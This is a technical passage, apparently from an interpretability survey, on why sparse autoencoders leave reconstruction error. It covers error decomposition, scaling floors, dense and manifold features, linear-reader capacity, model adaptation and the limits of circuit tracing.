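If an SAE's dictionary has no plural-subject direction, whatever that direction contributes to an activation $h$ ends up in the reconstruction error $e = h - \hat h$, along with every other mistake the SAE made on $h$. Researchers can compute this error for any number of activations and look for structure in it. Missing features in the error would point to a decoder limit, while activity that no short sum of directions can describe would point to a representational limit.

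### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error a linear function of the activation can predict. They took 329 public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B and fitted two regressions for each:

$$e \approx Bh + c, \qquad \|e\|^2 \approx a \cdot h + c'$$

The left-hand regression predicts the whole error vector, and the right-hand one predicts only its squared length. Both regressions use 150,000 activations for fitting and another 97,000 for measuring $R^2$, the share of the variance that the prediction explains.

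The regressions explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the error vector's squared length and 15 to 72% of the variance in the vector itself. Engels and colleagues summarise this as over 90% of the length and about half of the vector. In most layers of Gemma 2 9B, the full activation predicted the error's length better than the token's identity, the number of active features, the activation's length or the model's loss did. The token's identity did better only in the first few layers.

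They call the predicted part $Bh + c$ the linear error and the rest of $e$ the nonlinear error. Wider SAEs with the same number of active features had smaller errors, but in the two middle layers they studied most closely, nearly all the reduction came from the linear part. The nonlinear error stayed at about the same share of the activations' variance as dictionary size grew by orders of magnitude. In other layers it fell somewhat with width, although few SAEs were available there.

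Larger SAEs also had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. A small SAE's squared error on each token, multiplied by a single constant, predicted much of the variation in a larger SAE's errors. The extra directions therefore reduced the error a little on most tokens but still left large errors on the difficult ones.

### Missing, dense and introduced error

To explain these patterns, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense part, which could be noise or some nonlinear representation. An SAE that has learned approximate versions $\hat d_i$ of the $m$ most common features, with approximate weights $\hat z_i$, then has the error

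$$e = \sum_{i > m} z_i d_i + \text{Dense}(h) + \sum_{i \le m} (z_i d_i - \hat z_i \hat d_i)$$

The first sum contains the features missing from the dictionary. The last term is introduced error, which comes from mistakes in the features the SAE does have.

A linear function can isolate a missing feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others. For example, a missing plural direction $d$ of length one contributes $(d \cdot h)\,d$ to the error, which is linear in $h$. Error that the SAE introduces is harder to predict with a linear function because it depends on which features pass the encoder's threshold. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the linear error comes mostly from missing features and dense activity, while the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error.

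They tested this by training new SAEs on each kind of error. The SAE for nonlinear error explained 41% of the variance, compared with 46% for linear error, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small. If the nonlinear error contained hardly any features, we might expect a new SAE to explain much less than 41% of it.

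Another test measures how well a linear probe predicts the squared length of each part of the error. Suppose a vector is a sum of perpendicular features, each of which always has the same strength $s_i$ when it is active. Its squared length is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the active features, and the probe $a = \sum_i s_i d_i$ predicts it exactly. The squared length of the nonlinear error was notably less predictable than that of the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error is not a sparse sum of this kind. But varying feature strengths also make squared length harder to predict. For rarely active perpendicular features whose strengths follow an exponential distribution, the best linear prediction explains only 75% of the variance in squared length.

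Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries of several SAEs and computed new codes by gradient pursuit, a greedy search. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. If the encoder had introduced most of the nonlinear error, a much better encoder should have removed much of it. Either the learned directions are responsible, or gradient pursuit makes some of the same mistakes as the encoder, or the error comes from something else.

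SAEs at earlier points in the model helped more in predicting the error. Linear regressions on SAE reconstructions of the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output predicted between 4 and 14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and between 6 and 10% of the total error. Some of what an SAE loses at one layer is therefore available in sparse codes elsewhere, and that part of the loss is a decoder limit that comes from reading each layer separately. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is partly an artefact because the nonlinear error, $h - \hat h - (Bh + c)$, contains the reconstruction $\hat h$.

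### What the regression cannot separate

Missing features can also look nonlinear. Suppose activations are purely sparse sums, and the SAE recovers some features perfectly and misses the rest. The missing features account for a share $f$ of the variance. They are independent of the recovered ones, and both groups are spread evenly over all dimensions. In every direction, a share $f$ of the variance then comes from missing features, so the best linear prediction of the error is $fh$ (ignoring the constant). It explains only a share $f$ of the error, and the nonlinear error as a share of the total variance is

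$$f(1-f)$$

With $f = 0.2$, the regression would label 80% of the error nonlinear, although all of it consists of linear features that a better dictionary could recover.

Engels and colleagues saw this in a synthetic test. They built activations from 100,000 random vectors in 4,000 dimensions and simulated an SAE by leaving some out. With no noise or introduced error, the method should have reported no nonlinear error. Instead, plotting the variance explained against the number of missing vectors gave a parabola with its lowest point in the middle, as $f(1-f)$ predicts. They argue that random vectors are a poor imitation of real activations. The method worked much better when they used an SAE's reconstructions as the synthetic activations. Its estimates of dense and introduced error then correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise they had added.

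Real activations don't follow the simple formula either. When $f$ is below one half, the nonlinear error should shrink as the dictionary grows and $f$ falls, but it stayed nearly constant in the middle layers. So missing features spread evenly over the space can't explain the results on their own, though they may account for some of the nonlinear error.

Even a perfect split into linear and nonlinear error would not separate decoder limits from representational limits:

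| Source of the error | Where the regression puts it | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features with directions of their own | linear | decoder |
| Missing features that overlap with learned ones | partly nonlinear | decoder |
| All weights too small by the same factor | linear | decoder |
| Wrong features active, or directions slightly off | mostly nonlinear | decoder |
| Dense activity in directions of its own | linear | representational, for sparse methods |
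| Dense activity that overlaps with sparse features | partly nonlinear | representational, for sparse methods |

Engels and colleagues checked the possibility in the third row. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If the regression had only corrected this difference in length, its predicted error would have pointed in the same direction as the activation. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.5, so the regression also captured something else.

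Delisle and Tan instead split the error by direction, separating the axis along which massive activations vary from the rest of the space, which they call content. In the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, the content error as a share of content variance was typically only 2 to 5% larger than the total error as a share of total variance, so this axis is unlikely to explain the regression results. The axis matters more in other models. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B were partly aligned with it, which left almost none for the content.

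Delisle and Tan then removed the axis before training and added it back to the reconstruction. Before this change, the SAEs had left 12 to 33% of the content variance unexplained. The change reduced the content error by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models they tested, so most of the error remained. The part that was removed came from a decoder limit. The method resembles a proposal by Engels and colleagues to give SAEs a small dense channel for parts of the activation that sparse codes describe badly.

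### The floor in the scaling laws

A different way to look for a representational limit is to make SAEs larger and see where the error levels off. In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured the lowest error that SAEs on GPT-4 reached with a given amount of training compute, and fitted

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $L$ is the fraction of variance unexplained and $C$ is the compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own pretraining compute. The constant 0.09 is the error that the formula predicts would remain with unlimited compute.

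The error approaches this floor extremely slowly. The formula gives an error of 0.24 at one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute and 0.15 at all of it. An SAE would need about 800 million times GPT-4's pretraining compute to come within 0.01 of the floor. The estimate of 0.09 therefore depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond any amount of compute that anyone could test.

The other floor, for SAEs trained until they stop improving, is about 0.20 with 32 active directions and still 0.16 with 512. Training to convergence should reach an error at least as low as training on a limited budget, so the two floors can't both be the lowest error this kind of SAE can achieve.

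An error that falls very slowly as the dictionary grows can also look like a constant. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a control that Gao and colleagues ran on Gaussian data, which have no sparse structure. The error fell with dictionary size $m$ roughly as $m^{-0.04}$, compared with $m^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2 small. At these rates, making the dictionary a thousand times larger reduces the error by 24% on the Gaussian data and by 83% on GPT-2 small. In a mixture of the two, the slow component would be hard to distinguish from a constant. In GPT-4, such a component could come from unstructured noise, which would be a representational limit for sparse methods, or from a long tail of rare features that larger dictionaries pick up very slowly.

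Engels and colleagues fitted a similar curve for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with a floor of 0.186 according to the survey. That floor is higher than the nearly constant nonlinear error they measured there, and in their model the difference estimates the dense part. The estimate assumes that the fitted curve and the constant nonlinear error both continue at autoencoder sizes nobody has trained. It also assumes the regression recovers all of the dense activity and none of the introduced error.

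### Random errors of the same size

Reconstruction error weights all directions equally, but the model may be much more sensitive to some than to others. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions and, separately, with random points at the same distance from the original activations. For each replacement, he measured the KL divergence between the original and new next-token probabilities, which is zero if they are the same and grows as they differ more.

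SAE reconstructions of the residual stream had 2.2 to 4.5 times the effect of random errors of equal size. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7. The difference remained after the reconstructions were rescaled to their original length. It also remained when only one token's activation was replaced, which rules out errors accumulating across the text as the main explanation. The difference did not correlate with how common a token was. When Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random errors each, many had ordinary effects and others had far larger effects.

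Some difference of this kind is to be expected from geometry. For a small error, the divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top F e$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the model's output is to each direction. Suppose that 192 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions matter equally and the other 576 have no effect. A random error has on average only a quarter of its squared length in the sensitive dimensions. An error that lies entirely in these dimensions therefore has four times the effect. Missing a feature that the model uses would produce just such an error, but so would adding a little too much of that feature.

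Engels and colleagues report that later work by Heimersheim and Mendel, and then by Lee and Heimersheim, changed the baseline to random errors that pointed along the difference between two random activations. SAE errors were no worse than these random errors. This comparison is fairer because differences between activations lie in directions in which the model's activity varies. It removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but they still disrupt the model about as much as moving the activation the same distance towards that of an unrelated text.

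A commenter on Gurnee's post proposed that small changes to a feature have no effect on later layers. A random error would then do little damage because it changes every feature slightly, while an SAE error would do more because it changes a few features by a larger amount. If so, a large effect from an SAE error would even suggest that the SAE had found roughly the right directions but given them the wrong weights. Gurnee replied that SAE reconstructions should then always do more damage than random errors, which was not what he saw.

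Neither the linear nor the nonlinear part of the error is harmless. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. Even if the nonlinear error is an artefact of the SAE, it noticeably damages the model's predictions.

### What the missing part does in the model

An SAE with a small reconstruction error can still leave out something important. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 experiment on vectors that represent concepts in a language model. The researchers split each vector into two parts: a component built from directions that strongly affect the model's output, and the remainder. The first component contained 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's component put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping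 the remainder did so in 5%. The experiment did not involve SAE errors, and no one has replicated it. But if an SAE reconstructed only the remainder of such a vector, it would explain over 90% of the variance and lose most of what affects the answer.

Two studies measure how reconstruction relates to behaviour in SAEs themselves. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B to test how well the effects of individual features account for the model's behaviour when several features act together. The rank correlation between unexplained variance and errors in the sign of the combined effect was −0.11 for subject-verb agreement and closer to zero for two other tasks. *ReSAE* (2026) subtracts a linearly predictable component from the activations before training. Its SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones but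 preserved more of the model's predictive performance when the researchers replaced several layers at once.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) splits the reconstruction error into a part aligned with the directions relevant to the model's prediction and a part orthogonal to them. The model predicted text better with this method's reconstructions than with its own activations. Adding the aligned part of the error back reduced the loss by another 0.111, while adding the orthogonal part raised it by 0.33. The paper concludes that leaving out the orthogonal part sharpens the predictions. This is a mixed result for interpretability, because the reconstruction omits something the original model computes, even if that part is unhelpful.

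Experiments on grammatical number come closer to showing what the error does. In a sentence that begins "the keys that the guard drops", the model has to keep track of the subject's number across another noun and verb. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* studied this task in Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope SAEs. Removing the reconstruction errors from the residual stream completely destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a small group of SAE features in the later middle layers to their normal values recovered it. The model therefore needed the errors to compute those features, but no longer needed them once the features were restored.

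The post suggests that the errors contain intermediate steps that the model represents across several layers, so an SAE trained on one layer would capture only a fragment of each. This would be a decoder limit of methods that read one layer at a time. An attempt to test the suggestion by training a single dictionary on several layers was not completed.

The model might also fail without the errors because later layers then receive activations unlike any they received in training, even if the errors contain nothing about the subject. One could test this by swapping the errors between "the keys that the guard drops" and "the key that the guard drops" while leaving the sparse codes unchanged. If the model then becomes more likely to predict the verb form for the other subject, the errors carry information about the subject's number. Swapping only the linear or only the nonlinear part of the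 errors would show which part carries it.

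## Representations that do not fit a sparse linear dictionary

If swapping the errors changed the verb form, the researcher would know that the errors carry the subject's number, but not whether the SAE left it out because of a decoder limit or a representational one. To show a representational limit, researchers have to find a specific structure in the activations that breaks an assumption of the method, and then check that it comes from the model and not from SAE training.

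Researchers have found or proposed several structures that do not fit a sparse linear dictionary: features that are almost always active, features that depend on those at neighbouring positions, features that lie along a curve, and features that only a nonlinear method can separate. Other methods could describe most of these structures, so they show a limit of sparse linear dictionaries and don't make the activations impossible to interpret.

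### Features that are almost always on

SAE training favours rarely active features, yet many SAEs have features active on 10 to 50% of tokens. Some researchers treat these dense features as faults and have added training penalties to remove them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) tested whether dense features come from the training procedure or from the activations.

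They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, found the subspace spanned by its dense features, removed that subspace from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features. The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned far fewer dense features than the original or the control, at both dictionary sizes they tried. If the training procedure produced dense features regardless of the data, this SAE should have learned new ones.

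The test shows that something in those directions is active on a large share of tokens, but it doesn't show that each direction is one variable. Many rare features with small components along the same direction would also look like constant activity. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of their dense features are noisy mixtures of this kind.

The SAE usually represents this activity with pairs of opposite features. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner whose encoder row and dictionary direction both pointed almost exactly the other way. This fits Dorrell's analysis, in which an SAE without negative weights needs two features for a variable that runs along one line. Each pair accounts for up to one active feature on every token, so an SAE can represent some dense variables this way but not hundreds.

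Deleting directions and retraining doesn't show whether the model uses those directions, so Sun and colleagues tested this by intervening on the model. Some dense features at layer 25 respond partly to directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. The activity of one pair of these features closely tracked the model's uncertainty, and removing the pair made the model's predictions more confident. This effect was much smaller when the researchers held the normalisation factor fixed, which suggests that the model uses the pair's direction to adjust its confidence through normalisation.

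Other dense features seem to have no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair from layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one side of such pairs and asked a language model judge which side the resulting text resembled. For the most responsive pairs, the judge found 2 to 5% of cases unclear when its examples came from the same text, and 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. If these directions track the current topic, no single label would be right for them, however well the SAE reconstructs the activation.

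The study also found dense features that track distance from the start of a sentence, mark words such as nouns and verbs, or promote next tokens with a given first letter. It explains fewer than half of the dense features it found. A plural-subject feature could also be dense, so a researcher who discards dense features as artefacts might discard the one she is looking for.

### Features that depend on their neighbours

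An SAE encodes each activation separately, and its sparsity penalty is a sum over activations. Mencattini and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming the codes at different positions are independent. A vision model divides an image into a grid of patches, and shuffling the patch activations would not change the SAE's loss. The objective therefore does not favor a feature that covers a whole staircase over several features that each cover scattered pieces of it.

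An experiment on DINOv2, a vision model, showed that the assumption fails there. A patch's true neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image. The random patches control for what all patches in the image share, so the difference must come from position.

Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, first predicts a shared code for each patch from its neighbours, then encodes the remainder with a second set of features. Training rewards agreement between neighbours in the shared code and contrast in the second code. The researchers found the best feature for each type of object and measured its F1 score as a percentage of a linear probe's. With TopK encoders, Spatial-SAE raised this from 57.5% to 65.4%. It reconstructed the activations less well, especially their fine detail. The share of variance it explained was 0.11 lower than the ordinary SAE's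 for patterns that change slowly across the image and 0.37 lower for those that change quickly.

On synthetic images with known concepts, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better in 96% of comparisons, averaged over four types of encoder. The images were deliberately generated by a different process from the one the method assumes. The same two-part model did worse when trained without the reward for agreement and contrast, so the extra set of features doesn't explain the whole improvement.

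Spatial-SAE still describes each activation as a sum of a few directions. The fragmentation it removed was therefore a decoder limit of reading patches separately, although its cause was real structure in the activations. The study doesn't test whether DINOv2 uses this structure. The activations may simply inherit it from the photograph, where neighbouring patches resemble each other.

### Tiling a circle

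Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) extends the definition of a feature to several dimensions and gives a test for irreducible features, which cannot be split into simpler features that vary independently or occur separately. The test was applied to SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and it found the days of the week and the months of the year each arranged in a circle. The paper also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add days and months, for example to find the day two days after Monday.

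To see what a sparse dictionary does with a circle, take activations

$$h = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$$

with every angle $\theta$ equally likely. A two-dimensional unit describes them all with one plane and one angle. Now use $n$ evenly spaced directions with non-negative weights instead. If only one direction may be active, the nearest one leaves an average squared error of

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi/n}$$

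If two may be active, the two nearest directions reconstruct every point exactly, and their weights add up to $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$ on average.

| Directions | Share of the circle covered by each, one active | Variance unexplained, one active | Average sum of weights, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 4.2% | 0.006 | 1.01 |

Four directions are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly, but adding 20 more lowers the sum of the weights by 21%, so a sparsity penalty on the weights favors adding them. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on such a circle and found that the SAEs tiled it with increasingly narrow features. Each feature then looks like a separate concept, with no indication in its label that it is part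 of a circle.

Tiling could also use up features that the SAE needs elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues model an SAE as dividing $N$ features among concepts, with the $i$-th most common concept occurring in proportion to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If the loss on each concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it gets $n$ features, and $\beta < \alpha$, the number of concepts that get any feature at all grows only as

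$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, a dictionary 1,000 times larger would cover about 250 times as many concepts. In one simulation, only the most common concept was a curve that extra features kept fitting better, and an SAE with 100 million features found 3 million concepts. Rare concepts would then be missing even though they fit the sparse linear form perfectly.

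Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in practice. When their points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile and soon stopped benefiting from more features. Real activations may also vary this way.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish tiling from capture, in which a small fixed group of features spans the whole structure. They prove that an ideal search for codes captures a structure in a plane if two dictionary directions span the plane, the error is low, and every pair of dictionary directions has a cosine similarity below 1/3. A tiled circle breaks the last condition, since neighbours among eight evenly spaced directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The SAEs they examined mostly fell between tiling and capture, with many redundant features active together, some narrow and some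 broad.

Such a code still contains the circle. On synthetic data, Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by which tended to be active together and which excluded each other. Decoding each group on its own reproduced the original curves without any labels. The failure therefore comes from reading the features one at a time, and reading them in groups can correct it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling also explains some of the differences between training runs with different random seeds, because a circle has many equally good tilings.

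### Are the weekdays really a circle?

Fitting a circle through seven points shows little about the positions between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between two weekdays represent anything in a model. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, moved the activation around it in equal steps, and measured how the later layers responded. The response changed little near each day and rapidly in between. Small changes to the activation also had the least effect near the seven days. Earlier work had found this low sensitivity to be a sign of activations that the model normally produces.

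The gaps between days on the ring could naturally represent time of day, with Tuesday evening lying closer to Wednesday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that the circles respect a continuous notion of time. Gupta and colleagues found that early hours moved the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, but by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation along the ring hardly changed the hour that the model predicted for a train's departure, while moving it the same distance along a direction outside the ring that separates early from late hours changed the prediction by one to two hours.

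They also collected almost 50,000 passages of web text that ended in a weekday. The activations formed seven clusters with nothing between them. If weekdays are best described as seven separate states, seven narrow features can reasonably represent them, and tiling would be a fault only for continuous concepts.

The weekdays still don't fit the usual picture of a sparse dictionary, in which feature directions are nearly perpendicular. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart when measured from the centre of the ring, so their directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.6. A list of seven features also omits the order of the days, which the models need for weekday arithmetic.

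Other curves may be more continuous. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations between the centres of neighbouring concept values, the output changed gradually, for example when the model described temperatures. But Gupta and colleagues also got a smoother response when they moved the weekday activation at layer 28, near the output. Smooth steering is therefore weak evidence for a continuous representation unless it also occurs in early layers and ordinary text produces activations between the centres.

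### How many features a linear reader can separate

An activation can be an exact sparse sum of directions and still be hard for an SAE to read. A linear reader scores each feature by a dot product with the activation, and the other active features interfere with the score. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) calculates how many dimensions this reader needs.

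Let $k$ of $m$ features be active in $d$ dimensions, with directions drawn at random and weights between −1 and 1 that don't depend on the directions. Each active feature typically adds interference of about $1/\sqrt d$ to the scores of the others. The signs are random, so the total grows only as $\sqrt{k/d}$. For a given set of active features and no noise, every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true weight with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

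$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

A guarantee for every possible set is harder to achieve because it has to cover sets whose interference terms all have the same sign. For those sets, the total interference grows with $k$ instead of $\sqrt k$.

| Reader | Must work for | Dimensions needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | one given set of active features, with high probability | $k \log m$ |
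| Linear | every set of $k$ features | about $k^2 \log m$ |
| Nonlinear | every set of $k$ features | $k \log(m/k)$ |

The nonlinear reader is a search algorithm that is given the dictionary, such as the optimisation methods used as reference encoders. Its guarantee also requires the dictionary to satisfy the restricted isometry property.

Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions. If every active weight is 1, a threshold can separate active features from inactive ones when the error is below 0.5. With a 1% chance of failure, the first guarantee covers 16 billion features if ten are active at a time, but only about 9,000 if 20 are active. For the 73,728 directions of the Gemma SAEs described earlier, it allows 17 active features, whereas those SAEs use 80 to 320. The limit for a nonlinear reader depends on a constant that the theory does not specify. It would be about 450 active features if the constant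 were 1 and about 190 if it were 2.

The guarantee stops at 17, but 18 may still work. In Vompa's simulations, though, a slightly sharper version of the estimate came close to the actual failure rate when failures were rare, so the bound isn't very loose for random directions. Real dictionaries are not random, and a trained encoder can use weights that differ from the dictionary directions. Noise makes the problem harder, since reserving half of the permitted error for it quadruples the required dimension.

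Vompa counts ordinary SAEs as linear readers, because applying a ReLU to the scores does not increase the number of features they can separate. He also cites a proof that transformers can run iterative searches like LISTA. A language model could therefore pack its features too densely for an SAE's encoder to separate, yet still separate them in its own later layers. No one has shown that real models do this. If they did, the activations would still be sparse sums, and a stronger encoder with the right dictionary would be enough to recover the features.

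Some representations would not fit a sparse linear dictionary. For example, an activation could store a list of which features are active and how strongly, in a number of dimensions proportional to $k$. Vompa notes that such a code is fragile, because a small error in one entry can turn it into a different feature. Michaud and colleagues cite work by Csordás and colleagues in which recurrent networks, an older type of language model, learned to store sequences nonlinearly. Showing that a current model stores a concept this way would require a nonlinear reader that beats the best linear one on the same activations, as one can for the XOR of two bits. The nonlinear reader would also have to pass a control task, and an edit based on it would have to change the output as predicted.

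### Changing the model to suit the dictionary

Researchers can also hold the SAE fixed and change the language model. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted a trained SAE into a model and added a small correction $AB$ to each surrounding weight matrix $W$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with few parameters. They trained only $A$ and $B$ to bring the model's predictions with the SAE closer to its original predictions without it.

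After training on 15 million tokens, this closed 30 to 55% of the gap in loss that the SAEs caused in Gemma 2 models. The improvement was larger for sparser SAEs and bigger models.

In these Gemma experiments, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE. The SAE's input activations, codes and errors stayed the same, so the gain can't have come from a better decomposition. The later layers learned to make better use of the same imperfect reconstruction. At least 30% of the damage therefore came from the original layers' inability to handle the altered input, not from information permanently lost in the reconstruction. The same weakness may explain part of Gemma's collapse on subject-verb agreement when researchers removed the SAE errors.

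For another kind of SAE, they adapted all layers, including those before it. With seven SAEs inserted into Llama-3.1-8B at once, this reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. The early layers could also have shifted their activations towards what the dictionaries can express, so the lower loss may reflect both a better fit and a greater tolerance for errors. In both cases, a circuit found in the adapted model explains that model, and researchers would have to check that the original works the same way.

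A more thorough approach is to train the model to be decomposable from the start. Chen and colleagues cite two studies that trained a model and its SAEs together and reduced the loss gap, though only in toy settings. They also cite SoLU, an activation function that made more neurons interpretable without hurting performance. Another option is to hold most of a model's weights at zero during training, so that each unit has only a few connections to trace.

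If a model constrained to be decomposable predicts text as well as an ordinary one, the task doesn't require representations that resist decomposition. The ordinary model may still use them, because its training didn't penalize them. If the decomposable model predicts worse, the representations it lacks may have been useful, or the constraint may have made training harder.

### Can activations reveal the model's own features?

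Critics of SAEs raise a more basic objection, that no method can determine which quantities a model computes with if it uses only the activations of one layer. Suppose an activation has two numbers that are each 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. In model A, the next layer applies a ReLU to each number separately. In model B, it applies a ReLU to their sum and to their difference. The activations are identical, so a method that uses only them must produce the same dictionary for both models, even though the models compute with different quantities.

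Activations can also contain structure that the model does not use. If the inputs to a network lie on a complicated curve, the activations will usually lie on one too, even if the network does not use the relationship between the coordinates. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that shapes like the weekday ring can arise from statistical regularities in text. Unused structure can also be a by-product of computation. For example, a network that approximates $x^2$ with ten neurons may pass on only one weighted sum of them. The other nine dimensions of the activation do not affect the output, but an SAE still has to reconstruct them.

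Researchers can test features by editing them, which identifies features that don't affect the model's output but is less useful for choosing between dictionaries. In model B, editing the first number changes the output even though the model never uses that number on its own.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* offers a more direct comparison. For each prompt, the researchers took the 16 most active SAE features, removed many subsets of them, and measured how much of the change in behaviour they could predict by adding up the effects of individual features. They repeated this with random rotations of the 16 contributions, which span the same subspace and have the same sum. The effects of the SAE features were more additive than those of the rotations in all 18 pairs of model and task. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, adding up individual effects left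 about 2% of the variation unexplained with the SAE features and 12% with the rotations.

The later layers therefore respond differently to SAE features than to arbitrary axes, which the objection gave no reason to expect. But random rotations are a weak baseline, so the result doesn't show that SAE features are better than those of every other dictionary, such as one with separate "red" and "square" features where the SAE has a single "red square" feature.

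Others reply that it may not matter if an SAE learns "red square" and "red circle" instead of "red". Researchers want to know what a model represents in terms that people understand, and the two features together convey the same information as "red". Critics answer that this standard is too low. A layer's neurons also contain all of its information, and researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons were so hard to understand.

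A third response is to give the method information about the rest of the model. End-to-end SAEs learn to preserve the model's final predictions, and transcoders learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. This excludes some wrong dictionaries but not all. If an MLP only rotates a curve that the model doesn't otherwise use, a transcoder can still tile the curve with narrow features and map each one to its rotated copy. The resulting circuit would reproduce the MLP's output accurately and still describe concepts that the model doesn't use.

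## Errors that circuit tracing adds

Circuit tracing can produce a wrong circuit even when the transcoder has the right features. It takes several steps to get from the features to a readable graph, and each can lose or distort part of the computation. If a graph has no path from the plural-subject feature to "are", researchers have to check these steps before attributing the missing path to the model's representation or the transcoder's features.

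### What each step leaves out

Circuit tracing first replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%. Error nodes represent the part that the transcoder fails to reconstruct, and in some graphs they hide everything of interest. In one example, the model refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling. The researchers could not trace the refusal features back to their source because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

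Circuit tracing also treats each error node as a constant with no incoming edges, but in the original model, changing an earlier feature would usually change the later errors too.

The second step freezes the attention patterns. In "the keys to the cabinet", an attention head might copy the plural from "keys" to "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb. The graph can show this path, but not why the head attended to "keys" rather than other words, which is a large part of how the model finds the subject. Ameisen and colleagues describe a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph showed the model copying the letter B, but not how it recognised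 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

The graph also omits inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can explain the model's output. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku makes up an answer, a researcher may need to know what kept the "can't answer" features inactive, but those features don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

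The edges are exact only for the model's activity on the prompt. Changing that activity can push a feature across its threshold and switch it on or off, which the graph does not account for.

Pruning then removes the nodes with the least influence. The table shows the effect of pruning on one acronym prompt. Completeness measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for, counting removed nodes as errors.

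| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default pruning setting, 0.30 of the input is unaccounted for. With light pruning, only 0.13 is, so more than half of the gap in the default graph comes from pruning rather than from the transcoder. Pruning is most likely to remove computations that are spread over many weak features.

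### Completeness and replacement

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both start from the absolute values of the edge weights, rescaled so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the total influence of one node on another along all paths is the corresponding entry of

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

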